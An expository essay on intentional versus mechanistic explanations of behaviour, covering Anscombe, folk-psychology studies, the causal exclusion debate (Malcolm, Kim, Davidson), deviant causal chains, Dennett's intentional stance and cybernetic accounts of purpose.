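# Intentional and mechanistic explanations of behaviour, and the evidence that an action is self-initiated and intentional

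## Two ways of explaining behaviour

People explain behaviour in two main ways. An *intentional explanation* appeals to the agent's beliefs, desires, intentions or reasons. A *mechanistic explanation* appeals to the parts of a system, their activities and their organisation, and does not mention reasons. Philosophers have argued about how the two are related for well over two thousand years, and the debate now extends to psychology, neuroscience and the study of animals and artificial agents.

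Plato's *Phaedo* gives an early and still useful example, in which Socrates explains why he is sitting in prison awaiting execution. The anatomical explanation is that his bones are hard and jointed and his muscles contract and relax, so his legs bend. The other explanation is that the Athenians saw fit to condemn him and he thought it better and more right to stay than to run away. Socrates accepts only the second as the true cause. He grants that his bones and muscles are a condition, since he could not carry out his purposes without them, but the same bones and muscles would have carried him to Megara or Boeotia if he had thought it better to escape.

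This argument works well against the explanation Socrates is mocking, but less well against mechanism in general. The anatomical account covers only his legs, whereas a modern one would include his brain. His brain would presumably have been in a different state if he had decided to run, so the mechanism would have differed too. One question is whether the two kinds of explanation compete, so that a complete account of the brain would leave Socrates's judgement with nothing to explain. Another is what evidence could show that behaviour was intentional and began with the agent. Socrates tells Plato's readers his reasons, but an onlooker would see only a man sitting in a cell, and a man too frightened to run would look much the same.

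### Mechanisms with loops in them

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides mechanistic explanations into those that cite the earlier causes of something and those that cite the working parts that give a system its capacities. Both kinds require a mechanism. After about a decade of debate over rival definitions of "mechanism", many philosophers of science adopted a minimal one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) sets out: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. Some older definitions required regular behaviour. The minimal one does not, so it can cover human actions that happen only once, such as Socrates staying in prison to face execution.

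An intentional explanation also seems to show why an action was sensible given what the agent believed. Socrates's belief that running away would be wrong makes sense of his staying, and no fact about muscle tension does that. Some philosophers conclude that intentional explanations place a state in a rational order as well as a causal one. Many mechanists still hope to fit intentional explanations into a broadly causal picture, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls those proposals contested.

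Some mechanisms are linear, but many are not. In a *linear causal model*, influence runs one way, from prior conditions or stimuli to behaviour. The philosopher William Bechtel argued in *Mechanism and Biological Explanation* that a sequence of operations cannot explain how living things maintain themselves, and that the explanation needs cycles with positive and negative feedback.

Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018), in *Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation feedback controller*, reconstructed the three-dimensional flight paths of robber flies and killer flies as they pursued moving targets. In proportional navigation, the fly turns at a rate proportional to the rate at which the direction to the target changes. Each turn changes the fly's view of the target, and the new view determines the next turn. The fly's behaviour is therefore one of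 the causes of the stimulus, which a one-way model from stimulus to behaviour leaves out.

A mechanism can also contain a model of the world. *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey* (2024) found that the pursuits of predatory fish best fitted the hypothesis that a fish represents its own motion and its prey's motion separately, and forecasts each. The paper proposes that the forecasts come from "internal forward models", which are learned predictions of what the animal will sense as a result of its own movements. The evidence for this proposal about the brain is behavioural. The proposal is mechanistic, yet it has the fish acting on an anticipated future, so a mechanistic explanation need not treat an animal as merely reacting to stimuli.

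### Aboutness and purpose

The fish's forecasts might show *intentionality* in the philosophical sense, which follows the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano and means the property of being about something. John Searle, in a passage quoted in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017), counts beliefs, desires, intentions and perceptions among the states that have this property. In psychology, the word often means the property of being done on purpose, as when people ask whether someone broke a vase intentionally. A belief that it is raining is intentional in Brentano's sense because it is about the rain, but believing it is not something a person does on purpose, unlike opening an umbrella.

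The two senses of "intentional", being about something and being done on purpose, are connected, because an intention to open an umbrella is about an umbrella. Evidence that a mental state is about something does not by itself show that an action is done on purpose. A fish's prediction of where its prey will be is arguably about the prey, but showing that the fish intends to catch the prey would require a further argument.

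An action is intentional only *under a description*, so we can't say whether it was intentional until we specify which description we mean. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* (1957) is a starting point for most later work on the subject, imagined a man working a pump that supplies a house. He is moving his arm, pumping water and, because the water is poisoned, poisoning the people who live there. If he doesn't know about the poison, he is pumping the water intentionally but poisoning the people unintentionally. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* uses the example of Oedipus, who intentionally struck a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally struck his father.

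Anscombe sorts the descriptions by asking "Why are you doing that?", meaning for what reason. The question does not apply if the man was unaware of doing the thing, or knows about it only because he noticed it happening. He answers "Why are you pumping?" with "To fill the tank", but "Why are you poisoning them?" with "I didn't know I was." Anscombe also put a condition on the answers. A man who says he is doing one thing to bring about another must accept that he cannot have that intention while believing the other won't happen. If someone shows him that the pipe to the house is broken, and he agrees and goes on pumping, he can no longer claim to be pumping to fill the tank. This provides a rough test that does not rest entirely on his first report of his reasons.

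Anscombe and the philosopher Alvin Goldman count actions differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes someone who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar. Anscombe counts this as one action under two descriptions, while Goldman counts turning on the light as one action that generates another. On either view, even a perfect record of the pumper's movement would leave open whether he was a murderer, because a recording of his arm muscles could be identical whether he was ignorant of the poison or had put it there himself.

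### Goal-directed, intentional, self-initiated, conscious

Four properties get run together in discussions of agency, and evidence for one can look like evidence for the others:

- *Goal-directed* behaviour occurs because it leads to some outcome, and it changes when it no longer does.
- An *intentional* action is something the agent does on purpose, under some description of it.
- A *self-initiated* action begins with the agent and is not a response to an immediate outside trigger. Whether it takes more than that is in dispute.
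- A *conscious* action is one the agent is aware of. This can mean awareness of the movement or awareness of the intention behind it.

A tic in Tourette's syndrome needs no outside trigger, and the person may be fully aware of it. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* (Bonicalzi and Haggard, 2019) reports that patients perceive such movements as "compulsive" or "unwilled", even though the movements draw on brain areas that normally serve voluntary action. So a tic can be conscious, in the sense that the person notices it, without being intentional. It is also self-initiated, if beginning inside the patient's body is enough. But a patient who calls the tic unwilled is more or less denying that it began with *them*, which is why the definition of "self-initiated" is disputed.

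The fly's chase is goal-directed, at least in the modest sense that the fly changes course when its present course would miss the target. It is not self-initiated, because a passing target sets it off. The steering rule explains the interception without attributing a reason to the fly. The flight paths cannot show whether the fly has any conscious experience. When a driver brakes for a child in the road, the trigger is also entirely external, but the braking is intentional as well as goal-directed.

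Recent cognitive neuroscience often treats intentional actions as movements that no external stimulus triggers, as Bonicalzi and Haggard observe. This definition makes "intentional" and "self-initiated" equivalent, and it excludes the driver's braking, which is intentional but triggered by a stimulus. Bonicalzi and Haggard object that the definition specifies what an action is free from but not its goal. They suggest that awareness of one's intentions may distinguish intentional action from other voluntary behaviour. But if researchers make awareness part of the definition, they can no longer discover an unconscious intentional action. Some philosophers hold that an agent can start an action spontaneously, for no reason and with no prior intent. If they are right, an action can be self-initiated and lack the usual marks of an intentional one.

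### What people require before they call an act intentional

Philosophers' definitions may not match the everyday concept, which Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe investigated in a set of studies from 1997. *Judging Mens Rea* (Malle and Nelson, 2003) describes those studies as part of an argument about how courts should treat a defendant's state of mind.

Malle and Knobe asked people to rate 20 behaviours on an eight-point scale from "not at all" to "completely" intentional. Any two people's ratings correlated at 0.64 on average. About half the participants had received a definition of "intentional" beforehand, but this made no difference to how much they agreed, so people seem to share a concept of intentionality already. Another 159 students explained in their own words what it means to do something intentionally. Leaving aside those who offered only synonyms, 51% mentioned an intention to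 perform the act, 39% beliefs about the act or its consequences, 27% a desire for an outcome, and 23% awareness of the act while performing it, but no student mentioned all four.

Skill also affected whether readers called an action intentional, though no one seems to have mentioned it either. In one story, a novice at darts hits the triple 20, a very hard throw, on his first try, then misses badly. Most readers (77%) agreed that he wanted to hit it each time, but only 16% said that he hit it intentionally. In a version where he hit it twice in a row, 55% called even the first hit intentional.

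Another experiment distinguished trying to do something from succeeding on purpose. 132 students read about David, who flips a coin that lands on tails, which determines whether he and his friends go to a film. The researchers varied whether David wanted to go, whether he knew that tails meant going, and whether he had the skill to make a coin land as he liked.

| What readers learned about David | Judgement | Share who agreed |
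|---|---|---|
| Desire and belief | He tried to get tails | 81% |
| Desire only | He tried to get tails | 21% |
| Belief only | He tried to get tails | 31% |
| Desire, belief and skill | He got tails intentionally | 76% |
| Desire and belief, no skill | He got tails intentionally | 3% |

Malle and Knobe used these results to build a model with five components. People ascribe an intention to an agent who had a desire and a belief, and they call the act intentional if the agent also had the skill to do it and was aware of doing it. The evidence for skill is very clear, but the evidence that belief and desire are strictly necessary is weaker, because between a fifth and a third of readers thought David was trying even when one of them was missing.

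*Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* (Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reports two replications of the rating study, with 46 and then 817 participants. They again found high agreement and no sign that giving people a definition changed their ratings. People who took the actor's perspective gave somewhat higher ratings than people who took an observer's. The replications tested whether people share the concept but did not include the darts and coin cases, so the evidence for the five components still comes mainly from the original student samples.

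### Attribution is not possession

If the five-component model is exactly right, it would be a good account of what goes on in the person judging. In later work on desire and intention, Malle and Knobe (2001) set aside what those states ultimately are and studied how people use the concepts to interpret one another. Malle and Nelson make a related distinction for the courtroom between having a clear concept of intention and correctly inferring a particular defendant's intention from behaviour and circumstances. They say little about the second.

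People also apply the concept freely. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that viewers described moving geometric shapes as if the shapes had wants and plans. Thellman and colleagues showed 90 university students captioned photographs of "Ellis" in a kitchen, doing things such as mopping the floor, making a fantastic cake, burning a cake, or lying about having cooked the dinner. Ellis was a person for 47 students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. On a seven-point scale of how intentional the behaviour was, students gave the human an average of 4.14 and the robot 4.16, a difference well within chance. They did think the human had somewhat more control (4.61 against 4.08).

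Finding no difference between two averages does not show that people see robots and humans alike, and the averages hid differences on single behaviours. Thellman and colleagues also point out that students may have understood "intentional" differently when judging a robot, and that people can treat a thing as an agent without believing that it has a mind. Viewers of a Donald Duck cartoon follow his anger without supposing that he exists. People can likewise adopt what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the *intentional stance*, predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, without believing that it has them.

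The students' agreement does not show that the behaviour was intentional. They agreed closely about the robot, nearly as closely as about the human, but they saw only pictures and captions and had no information about what was happening inside the machine. Their evidence about the human, Ellis, was just as limited, since he was posing for the camera and may not have burned a cake or lied to anyone.

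## Raising a hand: can a reason and a brain process both explain it?

Suppose a woman in the audience at a talk raises her hand, and an observer, unlike the students who judged Ellis, can see everything going on inside her. As Marcus (2001) observes, we would normally say that she raised her hand because she intended to ask a question, but we would also expect a purely physiological account of how her arm went up, in which motor neurons fire and muscle fibres contract. Ordinarily nobody sees a conflict between the two explanations. But anyone who traces the whole physiological process will find no gap that her intention has to fill, and may start to wonder whether the intention did anything.

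### The argument, premise by premise

The worry becomes an argument with four premises:

- *Sufficiency.* The state of her nervous system a moment earlier was enough to make her arm rise.
- *Distinctness.* Her intention to ask a question is something other than that neural state.
- *Same event.* The neural account and her reason both purport to explain one thing, the rising of her arm.
- *Exclusion.* If one thing is enough to bring about an event, nothing distinct from it also brings the event about, unless the event has two independent causes.

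It follows that her intention did not bring about the movement. If reasons explain actions by causing them, then her reason explains nothing.

The exception in the last premise covers cases such as a house that burns down because lightning strikes it just as someone drops a lit match in the rubbish. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* explains that raising a hand is unlikely to be such a case, because billions of people act on reasons hundreds of times a day and each action would require a separate coincidence.

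Some dualists reject Sufficiency and hold that the mind contributes something the neurons do not. Most participants in the debate accept Sufficiency, partly because of the conservation laws in physics and partly because neuroscientists keep finding the neural processes behind more kinds of behaviour.

### Malcolm's man on the ladder

Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, imagined a complete neurophysiological theory that could explain and predict every human movement not due to an outside force. Its laws would have the form "whenever an organism of structure S is in neural state q, it makes movement m", with no mention of goals or intentions. His example was a man who climbs a ladder to fetch his hat from a roof, but the theory would also apply to raising a hand.

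Malcolm first rules out a compromise in which explanations by reasons are true but rest on more basic neural laws. For example, suppose that going without food for a certain time always makes people hungry, but only because it starves their cells. The law about fasting then depends on a more basic law about cells. Malcolm thinks explanations by reasons cannot depend on neural laws in this way, because a neural law could have been false, while the principle behind an explanation by reasons could not. If the woman wants to ask a question, believes she has to raise her hand to do it, and nothing stands in her way, she will raise it. If she didn't, we would conclude that she did not really want to ask.

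He seems to be right about the principle, but it doesn't prove as much as he needs. No biologist could discover that bachelors are married, yet whether a particular man is a bachelor depends on contingent facts. In the same way, whether this woman wants to ask a question may depend entirely on her neurons, even if wanting and doing are linked by definition.

Malcolm then argues that if the man's neural state was enough to send him up the ladder, he would have gone up in exactly the same way without intending to fetch his hat. But a cause has to be something without which the effect would not have happened, so no intention ever causes a movement. Since a purpose that never affected anyone's behaviour would not be a purpose at all, a consistent mechanist has to hold that nobody has purposes.

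This step does not follow from Sufficiency alone. The motion of the molecules in a pan of boiling water is enough to scald someone, but that does not mean the water would have scalded them even if it had been cold, because without the heat the molecules would not have moved that way. If the woman's intention is similarly tied to her neural state, then without the intention she would have been in a different neural state, and her arm would have stayed down. Alvin Goldman replied to Malcolm almost at once that the two explanations are compatible, as Jaegwon Kim recounts in *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion* (1993).

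Malcolm anticipated this kind of reply and tried to block it. On one version, the intention and the neural state are the same thing. He answered that this is not even a meaningful hypothesis, since verifying it would require finding out whether an intention is located in the brain. On another version, the neural state produces both the intention and the movement, while the intention itself does nothing. Malcolm objected that it could then have turned out that the state that makes people climb ladders always comes with an intention *not* to climb them, so that everyone always did the opposite of what they intended. That does seem absurd, but this objection doesn't apply to the identity view, and his argument against that view is weaker.

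Malcolm also drew a paradox from his conclusion. Asserting that mechanism is true is an intentional act, so anyone who asserts it provides a counterexample. Saying "I am unconscious" is similarly paradoxical, but other people can truly say that I am unconscious, whereas nobody could consistently assert mechanism. He wrote that the mechanist's motto should be "One cannot speak, therefore one must be silent." Malcolm accepted that this does not show mechanism to be false. In a postscript he admitted that he was "not entirely convinced" of his central claim, that a complete neural explanation and a complete explanation by purposes could not both hold.

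*Malcolm's Argument*, a course page from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, extends the reasoning to machines. It considers the argument that no machine acts autonomously because everything a machine does has a complete mechanical explanation. Given Sufficiency, if this argument is sound for machines, it is equally sound for the woman with her hand up, so it cannot show that people have intentions and machines do not.

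### Kim's version

Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, thinks there is a problem even without Malcolm's claim that the arm would have risen whatever the woman intended. He grants that what happens in her mind depends wholly on what happens in her body, a relation philosophers call *supervenience*, so her intention could not have been absent while everything physical stayed the same.

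Call her intention M, the neural state it depends on P, and the rising of her arm R. Applied to her case, the argument runs:

1. Suppose that M causes R.
2. R is a physical event, and a physical event that has a cause at a given time has a physical cause at that time. Kim calls this the *causal closure* of the physical domain. P is the obvious candidate, because P is enough for M, and M is supposedly enough for R.
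3. M and P are distinct, and this is not a coincidence of two independent causes. By Exclusion, one of them has to go.
4. If P goes, closure requires a physical cause of R again, and we face the same choice. So M goes.

This leaves a physical process that the intention accompanies but does not affect. Kim compares this to the successive shadows of a moving car, which follow one another regularly although no shadow produces the next. The same problem applies to thoughts that lead to other thoughts. To cause a decision to speak, the woman's puzzlement would have to cause the neural state on which the decision depends, and that state already has a neural cause.

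The boiling water example does not work against this version of the argument, because Kim thinks of a cause as something that produces its effect, and an event can depend on something that does not produce it. For example, if there had been no shadow, there would have been no car in the sunlight, but the shadow does not push the car.

Kim and Malcolm also draw different conclusions. For Malcolm, a complete neural theory would mean that people have no intentions. Kim concludes only that intentions cannot be causes if they are irreducible to anything physical, and he recommends giving up the irreducibility. To reduce a mental state, we define it by its typical causes and effects, and then find the physical state that fits the definition. Wanting to ask a question might be, roughly, the state that unclear remarks produce and that leads people to raise their hands and start composing sentences.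 If a certain neural state has these causes and effects in the woman, then her wanting to ask is that state, with all its power to move her arm. Another person, or a Martian, might have a different state with the same causes and effects. Kim thinks there is reason to believe that this works for intentions and other cognitive states, though not for the felt quality of experiences such as pain. So the exclusion argument does not debunk intentions, and on Kim's own view the woman's intention probably did raise her arm.

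In the 1980s, Kim allowed an event to have two explanations as long as one depended on the other. In *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation*, Moore (2016) says Kim later dismissed the corresponding idea about causes as "an empty verbal ploy". Moore argues that explanations should meet the same strict standard. In one of his examples, once we have a complete neural explanation of why someone fell asleep, we can discard the explanation that they were tired. Many readers will take that as a reason to doubt the strict standard.

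### One event under two descriptions

Donald Davidson, who did more than anyone to establish the view that reasons are causes, denied Distinctness, but without Kim's reduction. On his view, the woman's coming to want to ask a question is an event in her brain. We can describe it in terms of neurons or desires, much as we can describe what Anscombe's man at the pump did in several ways. No strict laws connect the two kinds of description, so the mental one does not reduce to the physical one. But both describe the same event, so there is no separate mental cause for the physical cause to exclude.

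The standard objection is that the event in the woman's brain may have moved her arm because of its electrical and chemical properties, and not because it was a desire to ask a question. Similarly, a heavy green pear tips a scale because it is heavy, and its colour has nothing to do with it. Davidson replied that events cause other events however we describe them, and do not do so "in virtue of" one property or another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers are unsatisfied with this reply, because the pear's weight so plainly matters and its colour does not. Identifying the intention with the brain event may therefore preserve it as a cause without showing that its being an intention made any difference.

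### What made the difference

On the philosopher James Woodward's *interventionist* account of causation, one thing causes another if intervening on the first, while holding other relevant factors fixed, changes the second. If we change the woman's intention, for instance by answering her question before she asks it, her arm stays down. Intervening on her motor neurons would also keep it down. So the intention and the neural process both count as causes, and Exclusion is false.

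Christian List and Peter Menzies use a closely related idea, that a cause must make a difference to its effect. The effect would have occurred with the cause, and would not have occurred without it. The woman's intention meets both conditions, but the exact pattern of firing in her brain meets only the first. Without that pattern, a slightly different one would probably have occurred, she would still have intended to ask, and her hand would still have gone up. List and Menzies can therefore keep a version of Exclusion but reverse it, so that the reason excludes the exact neural pattern as the cause. Jonathan Bennett similarly requires an intentional explanation to unify cases that no single mechanism covers.

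The result depends on what we are trying to explain. A slightly different firing pattern might have raised the arm a few milliseconds later or a centimetre higher, so the exact pattern makes a difference to the arm's exact path, even if it makes none to whether she puts up her hand. The result also depends on the factual claim that other neural routes would have led to the same act. That is plausible for raising a hand, but it is a matter for neuroscience, and a philosopher can't assume it for all behaviour.

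Michael Baumgartner found a more technical difficulty. To test whether the intention is a cause, the interventionist has to change it and hold the other factors fixed, including the neural state it depends on. But if the intention supervenes on that state, it can't change unless the state does, so it seems impossible to establish that the intention causes anything. Woodward answered that the test should not require us to hold fixed something that can't stay fixed when the intention changes. This seems reasonable, since we don't require someone testing the effects of boiling water to keep its molecules as slow as those of cold water. Still, anyone already convinced by Kim will think Woodward has adjusted the test so that the intention counts as a cause.

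Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, doubts that interventionism can favour explanations by reasons. Interventionists explain with variables, but their theory puts too few constraints on which variables they may choose, so it either fails to prefer the higher-level explanation or recommends explanations so abstract that they are almost empty. For example, we could invent a variable for whether *anything at all* that would raise the woman's arm had happened in her. We could use it to predict very well whether her arm goes up, but we would learn almost nothing about why. The difference-making test therefore gives good grounds for rejecting Exclusion, but it does not show that the woman's reason is the *best* explanation of the raised hand.

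Other philosophers reject Exclusion without relying on a special theory of causation. A boxer's fist moves a punching bag, and so do the knuckles that are part of it, but these are not two punches that happen to land together. If the neural process necessitates the intention, the two may be no more independent than the fist and the knuckles. Kim's supporters answer that this shows only that the intention is present whenever the neural process occurs, as the car's shadow is on a sunny day, and not that the intention causes anything.

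### Two questions or one?

A different reply disputes Same event. A. I. Melden, whom Malcolm quotes, held that causal explanations in biology explain bodily movements, while reasons explain actions. On this view, the neuroscientist explains why the woman's arm went up, and the woman explains why she raised it. Their explanations can't conflict because they answer different questions.

This is clearly at least partly right, since "Why did her arm rise so fast?" and "Why didn't she wait until the end of the talk?" call for different kinds of answer. But Malcolm argued that the two explanations are not fully separate. The man's going up the ladder consists of movements, and to say that he went up to get his hat is to claim that he wouldn't have made those movements otherwise. Likewise, if the woman's intention had nothing to do with her arm's going up, it is hard to see how it could explain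 her raising it. In *On Kim's exclusion principle*, Campbell and Moore (2009) examined several versions of the idea that the two explanations explain different things, and concluded that none of the standard ones entirely succeeds as a reply to Kim.

The distinction between questions remains useful even if it doesn't settle the dispute. Stoutland's *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation* separates a description of what someone is doing from an explanation of why. When a man moves his arm from side to side and means it as a wave, calling it a wave describes the movement by its purpose. He may be waving because a friend waved at him, or to get a taxi. The woman in the audience is asking for a turn to speak, and she is doing it because the last slide confused her. An observer could be right about what she is doing and wrong about why.

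### Acting "in order to"

Some philosophers think the mistake is to treat reasons as causes. Scott Sehon defends a teleological account, which Stoutland sets out and criticises. On this account, we explain the raised hand by saying that she raised it *in order to* ask a question. The explanation refers to a future state of affairs that her behaviour aimed at, not to an earlier state that caused her arm to rise. If that is the right form of explanation, the exclusion argument does not apply to it, and the neural process can be the only cause of the movement.

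Sehon thinks we can attribute purposes to something only if two principles apply to it. It must act in ways that are appropriate to its goals, given its circumstances and beliefs, and those goals must be of value from its point of view. He thinks these principles exclude heat-seeking missiles and probably wasps, but include cats.

Davidson challenged any account of this kind by pointing out that someone can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose the woman wants to understand the last slide and also wants the head of the department to notice her. Raising her hand would serve both purposes, but she raises it only because she wants to understand the slide. Both reasons make sense of the action equally well, so making sense of it can't distinguish the reason she acted on from the other. Davidson's answer is that she acted on the reason that caused her to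 act.

Sehon answers with counterfactuals. If she would still have raised her hand had the head of department stayed at home, but not had the speaker just explained the slide, she was acting in order to understand. For Sehon, these are facts about what her behaviour was directed at, and they do not rest on hidden causes.

This is a good method for finding out someone's reason, and a believer in causes would use it too. It is less convincing as an account of what *makes* one reason the one she acted on. She would have kept her hand down if the speaker had explained the slide, and the obvious explanation is that her wish to understand was moving her to raise it. Sehon can treat the counterfactuals as basic, but he must then explain why they hold so reliably of creatures with brains. By his own account, as Stoutland reports it, physical science cannot explain this, and the success of explanations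 by reasons is left as a brute fact.

Stoutland objects instead that many intentional actions are not means to anything. People wave back at a friend, comfort a child who has fallen off her bicycle, or swim in the morning because they enjoy it. Their reasons explain what they do, but rewriting them all as goals would distort them. He agrees with Sehon that explanations by reasons do not rest on strict laws, but holds that many are still causal in a broader sense. Non-causal theories remain a minority position, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces much of the opposition to them to Davidson's challenge.

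### The nervous climber

Davidson also found a serious problem for his own view. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens, and the other man falls. The climber's desire and belief would make sense of letting go, and they caused his grip to loosen, but he did not let go intentionally.

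Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*, in which the right mental states cause the right movement in the wrong way. The woman in the lecture hall, for example, might want to ask her question and become so anxious at the prospect of speaking in public that her arm jerks upwards. Her desire to ask caused her hand to go up, but she did not raise it on purpose. The standard causal theory therefore requires that mental states cause an action "in the right way", and its defenders have spent decades trying to say what the right way is.

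On the most promising repair, an action is intentional if the intention sets off the movement, guides it throughout and would correct it if it went off course. When the woman raises her hand intentionally, she continues to control it. If the person beside her leans over and blocks her arm, she moves it round them, and if the speaker calls on her halfway, she lowers it. An anxious jerk of the arm isn't controlled in this way, and neither was the climber's loosening grip. His grip would have loosened just the same if letting go had suddenly become pointless, say because the other man had found a foothold.

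Guidance alone cannot be enough, since the robber fly corrects its course continuously and its steering rule needs no intention. The correction must also depend on what the agent intends. A tremor-damping reflex might steady the woman's arm perfectly well whether or not she still has a question.

Lilian O'Brien argues that this kind of repair leaves causal theorists with a dilemma. A simple account of the right causal route counts cases like the climber's as intentional, but an account strict enough to exclude them also excludes intentional actions that come about by an unusual route. She thinks we can't tell a deviant route from a merely unusual one without considering the agent's perspective. If she is right, a purely causal definition of intentional action probably can't be given. Guidance could still be good evidence of intention, just as a fever is good evidence of infection without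 being part of its definition.

### What finding the mechanism settles

On most views that make room for both explanations, a complete neural account of the raised hand does not show that the woman didn't intend to raise it. The neuroscientist may have discovered how her intention moved her arm. Concluding that she had no such intention requires a further premise, such as Distinctness or Exclusion, and these are philosophical claims that no brain scan can establish. Likewise, Benjamin Libet's finding that brain activity starts before people report deciding to move counts against the decision only if that activity is not part of deciding.

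Some mechanisms would count against her having raised her hand, and Malcolm described two of this kind. In the first case, a man turns a doorknob intending to open the door, but a concealed electric motor, unconnected to the knob, opens it at that very moment. The man did not open the door, even though it opened as he intended. In the second, a boy appears to be running after a ball while a technician controls his limbs by altering the states of his nervous system. Both mechanisms bypass the agent. Malcolm thought that ordinary neural causes would do the same, but the woman's neurons are part of her. If the compatibilists are right, she raises her hand by means of them.

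An observer can look for a bypass by changing the woman's reasons. If the speaker answers her question and the arm goes up anyway, her wish to ask was probably not moving it. If it stays down, and goes up again when a new slide confuses her, that is evidence that her reasons control her arm. A single raised hand provides very little evidence of this kind, however closely anyone records it. Malcolm supposed that the inner processes might be exactly the same when the technician was in control as when the boy seemed to be running for the ball. In that case a recording of those processes would not distinguish the two, and an investigator would have to find out whether the process began with the boy seeing the ball or with the technician.

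## Thermostats, chameleons and monkey calls: when intentional explanation adds something

Unlike the woman who raised her hand, a thermostat or a monkey that screams at a leopard can't say why it did what it did, so anyone who credits them with beliefs and desires has to justify this from what they do and how they work. One justification is that an intentional explanation predicts their behaviour well. On a stricter view, it also has to bring together behaviour that no simpler explanation covers.

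### Predicting a chess computer and a mouse

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three ways a player could predict a chess computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, the player works out what the circuits will do from their present state and the laws of physics. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. From the *design stance*, the player ignores the physical details, assumes that the machine works as designed, and follows its program through to the move. People likewise expect an alarm clock to ring on time whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, the player works out the best move given the aims of chess and the computer's information, and expects the computer to make it. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

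Design-stance predictions fail when the machine breaks down, but intentional predictions can fail even when it works as designed, because its designers may have left a weakness in its play.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, breaks an intentional prediction into steps. They are easy to follow with an example from his earlier paper, a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one hole and some cheese at another:

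1. Decide to treat the mouse as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation. It has a clear view, so it believes that there is a cat on the left and cheese on the right.
3. Work out what it ought to want. Survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain are on the standard list.
4. Predict that it will do whatever serves those desires best if its beliefs are true. It will go right.

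In the second step, we assume by default that the agent believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a lie or an illusion, and so do bizarre desires. When a prediction about a person fails, we usually suppose that he didn't hear, or wanted something else, before we suppose that he is irrational.

Dennett came to draw a stronger conclusion from this success. In 1971 he wrote that to call something an intentional system is to claim only that ascribing beliefs and desires to it explains and predicts what it does, not that it *really* has them. By 1981 he held that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word", and that there is nothing more to having beliefs. He thought the pattern in people's behaviour was beyond serious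 doubt, but he treated the idea that the brain has a matching pattern, with a separate part for each belief, as a hypothesis that might turn out false.

### The lectern's beliefs

Dennett himself raised the worry that this lets too many things count as having beliefs. Suppose that a lectern is fully rational, believes it is at the centre of the civilised world, and wants above all to stay there. We would predict that it will stay put, and it does. If accurate prediction were enough for having beliefs, the lectern would have them, and so would everything else.

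Dennett answers that we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people and animals, the intentional stance gives us predictions that we often can't get in any other practical way. But this seems to make having beliefs depend on how clever the observer is. Robert Nozick illustrated this objection with imaginary Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone, as an engineer can predict a thermostat. It seems that, to them, we would not have beliefs.

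Dennett thinks the Martians would be missing something real. They can predict the exact movements of a stockbroker's fingers on the telephone when he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But unless they also see that countless other finger movements would have had the same effect on the market, they have missed a pattern that exists whether or not anyone needs it. List and Menzies make a similar point about the raised hand.

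This is a good reply to the Martians, but it still counts a great many things as believers. Dennett applies the strategy to clams, and to apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. He also reports that an electrician protected his water pump by reasoning that lightning wants the best path to ground and can be tricked into taking a worse one. He calls some of these uses dubious or merely metaphorical, but he doesn't think a sharp line separates a thermostat from a person. If someone wired a thermostat differently, its internal state could just as well be about the water level in a tank. A thermostat that could also see shivering occupants and shop around for fuel would be much harder to use for anything but heating a room. Dennett thinks its states would then be more definitely about heat, and that real belief begins at no particular point.

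A single action can also be explained by too many combinations of belief and desire. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, imagines an animal climbing a tree. Perhaps it wanted to get warm and thought there was a fire up there, or it wanted food and thought the treetop was edible, or it wanted a mate and expected to find one. Researchers on artificial agents have since proved a general version of this problem as a theorem. Bennett proposes tying beliefs to what the animal's senses are picking up, and assuming that its desires stay the same unless something visible, such as a large meal, has changed them. We can then test an explanation of today's climb against what the animal does tomorrow. These constraints rule out the fire explanation, but they still let us attribute beliefs and desires to a thermostat, because its "belief" follows the temperature and its "desire" stays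 wherever someone sets the dial.

### How feedback gives a machine a purpose

Purposes once seemed hard to fit into a mechanistic explanation, because a goal lies in the future and causes come before their effects. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow showed how to avoid this problem. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the paper grew out of wartime work on anti-aircraft fire. Wiener and Bigelow had tried to build a device to predict where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell could reach it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as *negative feedback*, in which the gap between a system's present state and its goal controls what the system does next.

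A torpedo that homes in on its target is purposeful in this sense. A clock was built for a purpose but isn't itself purposeful, because its hands aren't moving towards any final position.

A thermostat is perhaps the simplest case, though the 1943 paper does not discuss it. Suppose one is set to keep a room at about 68 degrees Fahrenheit. When the temperature falls to 66, a switch closes and the boiler comes on. When the boiler has warmed the room to 70, the switch opens again. The thermostat's output changes its own input, as the robber fly's turns do, yet every step has an ordinary earlier cause. The switch closes because the room is already cold, and the later warmth plays no part in closing it.

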